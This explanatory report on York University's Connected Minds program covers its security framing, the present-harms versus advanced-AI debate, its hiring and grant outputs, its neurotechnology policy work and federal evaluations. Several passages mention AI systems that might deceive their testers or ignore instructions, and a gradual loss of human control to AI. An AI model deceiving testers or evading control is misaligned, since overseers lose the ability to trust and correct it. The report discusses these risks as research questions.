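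Connected Minds and other Canadian AI research can mean different things by "security". A conventional security specialist tries to keep unauthorized people out of a system. At a workshop described in Connected Minds' *Data as Relation* (2026), Daisy and Julianna Peter-Paul extended the idea to protecting community knowledge. In their view, access to information does not give someone the right to use it. An AI company could obtain a recording without breaking into a system and still violate a community's authority over it.

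Connected Minds has moved somewhat closer to AI safety. Its 2026 seed grant priorities include "dual-use" technologies, which have civilian purposes but could also serve military or other sensitive ones. Applicants may study possible misuse, safeguards and gaps in governance. But the emphasis is on institutions and policy. None of the five Team Grants focuses mainly on finding out whether an advanced AI system is deceptive or can be kept under control.

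### Should present harms or advanced AI come first?

Researchers disagree about whether that is a serious omission. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues argued for putting present harms first in their 2023 *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They were responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said its focus on imagined future minds distracted from harms companies were already causing, including exploiting workers, taking data, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They also wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say in how society responds, which is close to the reasoning behind co-creation.

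Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for urgent work on advanced systems in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They warned that developers were racing to build AI that acts and pursues goals on its own, without knowing how to make it reliably follow human intentions. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. If they are right, programs like Connected Minds leave a major danger largely unaddressed. For example, researchers could remove dialect bias from a model and still have no way to tell whether it would deceive its testers.

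Others see the two sets of problems as connected. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Companies and governments would depend less on people, and have less reason to serve them, as AI replaced human workers, creators and officials. Many separate decisions to use AI could together change a society in this way, which is the kind of effect Connected Minds set out to understand and predict. Two of the paper's co-authors, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, work at universities in Toronto and Montréal.

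Social research on AI overlaps with technical safety research, but choosing between them is still necessary. Studying institutions could help a government notice that people are losing influence over decisions, but developing a technical method for stopping an AI agent that ignores instructions requires different experiments and, often, different experts.

Canadian research funding only partly supports the complaint that present harms are neglected. CAISI's $50 million is less than half of either the Connected Minds grant or SSHRC's spending on AI-related projects from 2020 to 2024. The comparison is rough, because Connected Minds also pays for neuroscience and health research, some SSHRC projects help businesses adopt AI, and CAISI funds some work on present harms such as dialect bias. Still, these sums give little reason to think that safety research has crowded out social research in Canada.

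## What has Connected Minds produced, and whom has it influenced?

Connected Minds has filled roughly two-thirds of the faculty positions it promised and funded at least 19 research projects. It has also begun policy work on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter nervous system activity). It is much harder to establish what its research has found, or whether any government has acted on it. Most of the public information comes from York, Queen's and the program itself. Federal reviewers were due to examine its progress in 2026, but their assessment does not appear to be public.

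### Hiring, training and membership

Connected Minds named 20 Research Enhanced Hires in its 2025 impact report, which seems to be the latest full count. It says three more, Nina Wang, Hannah Tarder-Stoll and Shweta Mahajan, spoke at the 2026 retreat. That makes at least 23 of the promised 35 hires, about halfway through the grant.

| | Promised or announced in 2023 | 2025 impact report | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
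| Faculty hires | 35 | 20 | At least 23 |
| Trainees | 385, including outside stakeholders | 73 | Not known |
| Academic members | No known target | 270 | More than 300 |
| Partners and collaborators | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 90 |

Professors who already worked at York could count towards the hiring target, because York's one-year account of its Canada First Research Excellence Fund program describes the commitment as 35 "strategic faculty hires, research Chairs or equivalent levels of support". Each person receives $100,000 to start research, $25,000 a year for research costs, and a salary top-up, a lighter teaching load or both. The impact report lists the 20 hires without start dates, so it does not show how many came to York or Queen's because of the program.

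Support for existing faculty can also produce research. Michael Kalu, a York professor who studies aging, used a lighter teaching load to meet with older Black people, other older people of colour, and their families about a wearable device to help older people stay mobile.

Queen's University promised nine tenure-track posts as its share, according to the university's *Ali Etemad joins Connected Minds extended team* (2023). Of the 20 people in the impact report, five work at Queen's and only four are in York's engineering school. Others work on intellectual property law, disability, screenwriting and the history of propaganda.

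The trainee figures count different things, so they don't show that the program had reached 19 percent of its target. In the federal abstract, Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *York University*, the 385 are "trainees and cross-sector stakeholders" in a program of short credentials, so a hospital manager who took one course might count. Queen's University described 385 new positions for graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, including 77 of its own. The 73 in the impact report seem to be students and fellows whom the program chose by competition. Connected Minds was still far short of its target in 2025 if Queen's definition is used, but the 73 may leave out many of the people who count under the abstract's definition.

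Membership has grown, but it measures interest in the program more than output. Under Connected Minds' *seed grants* rules, only registered members can apply, which gives professors a reason to join before they have done any work with the program. The partner total, which York University (2026) put at more than 90 in July, is also hard to interpret because it does not distinguish a hospital that helps to run a study from a company with a much looser connection.

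### What the research grants have paid for

Connected Minds awarded six seed grants in March 2024, according to Education News Canada's *Connected Minds awards inaugural seed grants* (2024). It awarded eight more in a second round, according to York University's *Connected Minds awards second round of funding*. The 14 grants, worth up to $75,000 each, total at most $1.05 million, compared with up to $7.5 million for the five Team Grants of 2025.

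Many of these projects have little to do with AI. Joseph DeSouza is studying how relearning Cree affects people's health, including brain function and emotions. Liya Ma compares how marmosets and humans detect their own mistakes. Usman Khan's project does use machine learning to help treat water in a Ugandan refugee settlement.

In her second-round project, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari is designing benchmarks, or standard tests, for unfairness in large language models. The work concentrates on sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. A simple test changes only the social group that a sentence mentions, then checks whether the model's rating changes. Seyyed-Kalantari wants to score models for bias involving race, gender, religion and social status, among other things, and to reduce the biases that the tests reveal.

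Elham Dolatabadi's project combines three ways of observing the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow with a scanner, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy tracks them with light. Dolatabadi hopes to make brain-computer interfaces cheaper and easier to get. A model trained on data from all three methods might extract more information from headsets, which are much cheaper than scanners.

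Both projects involve the Vector Institute, which York University calls a partner of Connected Minds. This is better evidence of cooperation than a shared affiliation, but both project leaders already had ties to Vector, and the grants are small.

The program also pays for prototypes, with up to $20,000 for a first phase and $50,000 for a second. Its first award went to Alvine Belle for CiteFair, a tool that addresses gender bias in citations by computing researchers. Niloufar Beyranvand of York, who works on evaluating whether legal AI is trustworthy, spoke on the prototyping panel at the 2026 retreat. In July, a York team was developing a knee brace that uses sensors and AI to guide decisions about recovery (YFile, *York U team creates intelligent knee brace to transform recovery, mobility care*, 2026).

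York describes the aims of Seyyed-Kalantari's, Dolatabadi's and Beyranvand's work but gives no benchmark scores, error rates or clinical results. New projects need time to produce findings, but seed grants last two years, so the six from March 2024 should have ended in 2026 and their results are now due.

The impact report gives no total for publications either, but it mentions five papers that benefited from the program's support. Christopher Barrett of McGill called that support "instrumental" in three papers from his collaboration with York. Farhana Zulkernine of Queen's visited the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates, and the work there led to two peer-reviewed papers. Connected Minds does not give the titles, so readers cannot easily check what the papers found or who else funded them. A travel award covers at most $10,000 a visit, so other funders probably paid much of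 the cost.

The report is more precise about spending, though the figures don't show what researchers learned. Connected Minds had awarded $155,573 for travel by 27 scholars and trainees, $81,577 for 15 activities to share research, and $180,000 to support Indigenous academics in science and engineering at Queen's. It also sets aside $200,000 a year to give members cheaper brain scans.

A paper's funding acknowledgement is a much better guide to whether Connected Minds supported the research than the author's membership in the program. Connected Minds paid for Seyyed-Kalantari's benchmark project, while CIFAR funds the network on dialect bias that she co-directs. Connected Minds also helps to support her position at York, so it contributes indirectly to her other research. A paper by another of its 300 or so members may have had no support from the grant.

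### Policy work on neurotechnology

The program's main policy project is a partnership with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. York University announced it on 28 July 2026 as a 16-month pilot, which would end in late 2027. The partners plan to work on UN standards, Canadian legislation and guidance for regulators. In the announcement, they promise "tangible policy outputs" but do not name a bill they hope to change or give a date for a first publication.

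They have chosen a subject on which Canadian law has few specific rules. *The need to build governance rails for AI and neurotechnology* (Burns, 2026) explains that federal privacy law treats brain data only as a type of biometric data, with no consent rules of its own. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data, and California and Colorado have added it to their privacy laws. Burns also cites an audit of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies by the NeuroRights Foundation, an advocacy group, which found that only one placed meaningful limits on sharing users' data with others. A well-drafted proposal from the pilot could therefore be useful, but Parliament would still have to adopt it.

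Connected Minds has also responded to a report on neurotechnology in justice systems that UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued in August 2026. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the report's recommendations, which do not bind governments. Guterres asks states to ban any compulsory use of neurotechnology in these systems, including brain-based lie detection and devices that claim to read thoughts or memories. He also wants independent scientists to test the methods behind brain evidence proposed for use in court.

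Some police forces already use such methods. Inside BCI describes a test used in India in which the suspect hears descriptions of a crime while a headset records brain waves. Software then searches the recording for patterns that supposedly reveal first-hand experience of the crime. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that police could not force people to take a related brain-wave test, but testing with consent remains legal. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reported a further risk, that data from a consumer gaming or wellness headset could end up in court.

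Connected Minds published its response, *Advancing Neurotechnology Through Responsible, Human-Centred Innovation*, in November 2026. Much of it describes the program's approach, including its work with patients, health care providers and policy makers. It also presents the federal grant as a significant example of Canada's commitment to human rights and responsible innovation. The grant is weak evidence of that commitment, because the program won it in a competition open to every field.

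The UN report's public call for input closed on 9 March 2026, according to The Advocates for Human Rights, more than four months before York announced the CIGI partnership. The partnership therefore could not have influenced the report through that call, though individual members could have contributed on their own.

One documented example of a Canadian researcher's influence is the UN report's discussion of how courts treat evidence from neuroscience, which cites and relies on research by Jennifer Chandler, a law professor in Ottawa, according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*. No public body is known to have used the Connected Minds statement in this way, and the CIGI pilot has been running for only a few months. Even a UN citation would not show that a government had changed its law.

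Connected Minds can look more influential than it is because its experts also hold other roles. Health Canada has supported guidance on neurotechnology ethics with Judy Illes, who chairs the program's External Advisory Board. But Illes also directs Neuroethics Canada, and Burns does not link the guidance to Connected Minds. There is even less evidence that the program has influenced national AI policy, since AI for All does not mention it.

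### The midterm review

The federal midterm review should provide a more demanding test than the program's own reports. The Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF)* (2025) set out the plan for all 11 winners of the 2022 competition:

1. By the end of September 2025, each program refines its targets and the measures it will use to track them.
2. In March 2026, it reports its results so far, along with its budget, governance and progress on equity.
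3. A separate panel for each program visits it and assesses its progress.
4. A board considers all 11 programs together, and the secretariat's steering committee makes the final decision.

For faculty hiring, Connected Minds might list a baseline of zero, a target of 35 by 2030 and 23 hires so far. The panel could then see whether the program was on schedule and ask whether the 23 professors were new to the universities.

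Programs could revise their targets six months before reporting on them, which is a weakness in the process. The secretariat wanted the targets to match the review criteria, but a program could also have replaced a difficult target with an easier one. Reviewers can check for this because they receive the original application.

In 2024, York said that the federal Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat had commended the program's progress during a site visit. York's own account of an early visit doesn't replace a review that measures the program against its targets. Annual reports don't provide that assessment either, because the secretariat doesn't use their narrative sections to evaluate progress or compare programs.

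No midterm decision on Connected Minds appears to be public as of December 2026. The program opened its RISE competition with IVADO in October, so it still had money to award, but this does not indicate what the reviewers thought of the program.

### How the government evaluated the national AI strategy

The public can learn much more about the results of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the strategy's second phase up to March 2025. The evaluators examined program data, ran surveys, interviewed 38 people and studied four projects in detail. They compared results with targets, including some that the strategy had missed:

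| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 135 by March 2026 | 129 in 2023–24 |
| Graduates whom the chairs supervised | 160 | 310 in 2023–24 |
| Peer-reviewed publications from the national institutes | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 a year |
| Institute projects on AI's effects on society | 2 a year | 14 to 25 a year |
| Canada's rank in Stanford's AI index | 2nd | 3rd |

The evaluators also found that a project to give AI researchers more computing power had fallen one to two years behind on most of its main tasks.

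The industry department evaluated its own strategy, so the assessment was not fully independent. All 38 interviewees came from groups that manage, advise or receive money from the strategy. Only 20 to 30 percent of the institutes' business partners answered the surveys, and satisfied firms may have been more likely to respond. Some targets were also very low, such as a total of two projects a year on AI's effects on society from three national institutes.

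The evaluators asked questions that would be useful at Connected Minds. Among the chairs who responded, 42 percent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money, and 27 percent said their research had policy or program applications. These are the researchers' own estimates, but they are more direct evidence of the funding's effects than a count of members or partners.

The evaluation also found poor coordination between the strategy and other federal programs, including those of the granting agencies that fund Connected Minds. But its main recommendation on this covers only the strategy and the industry department's other AI initiatives, so the department could carry it out in full without involving Connected Minds.
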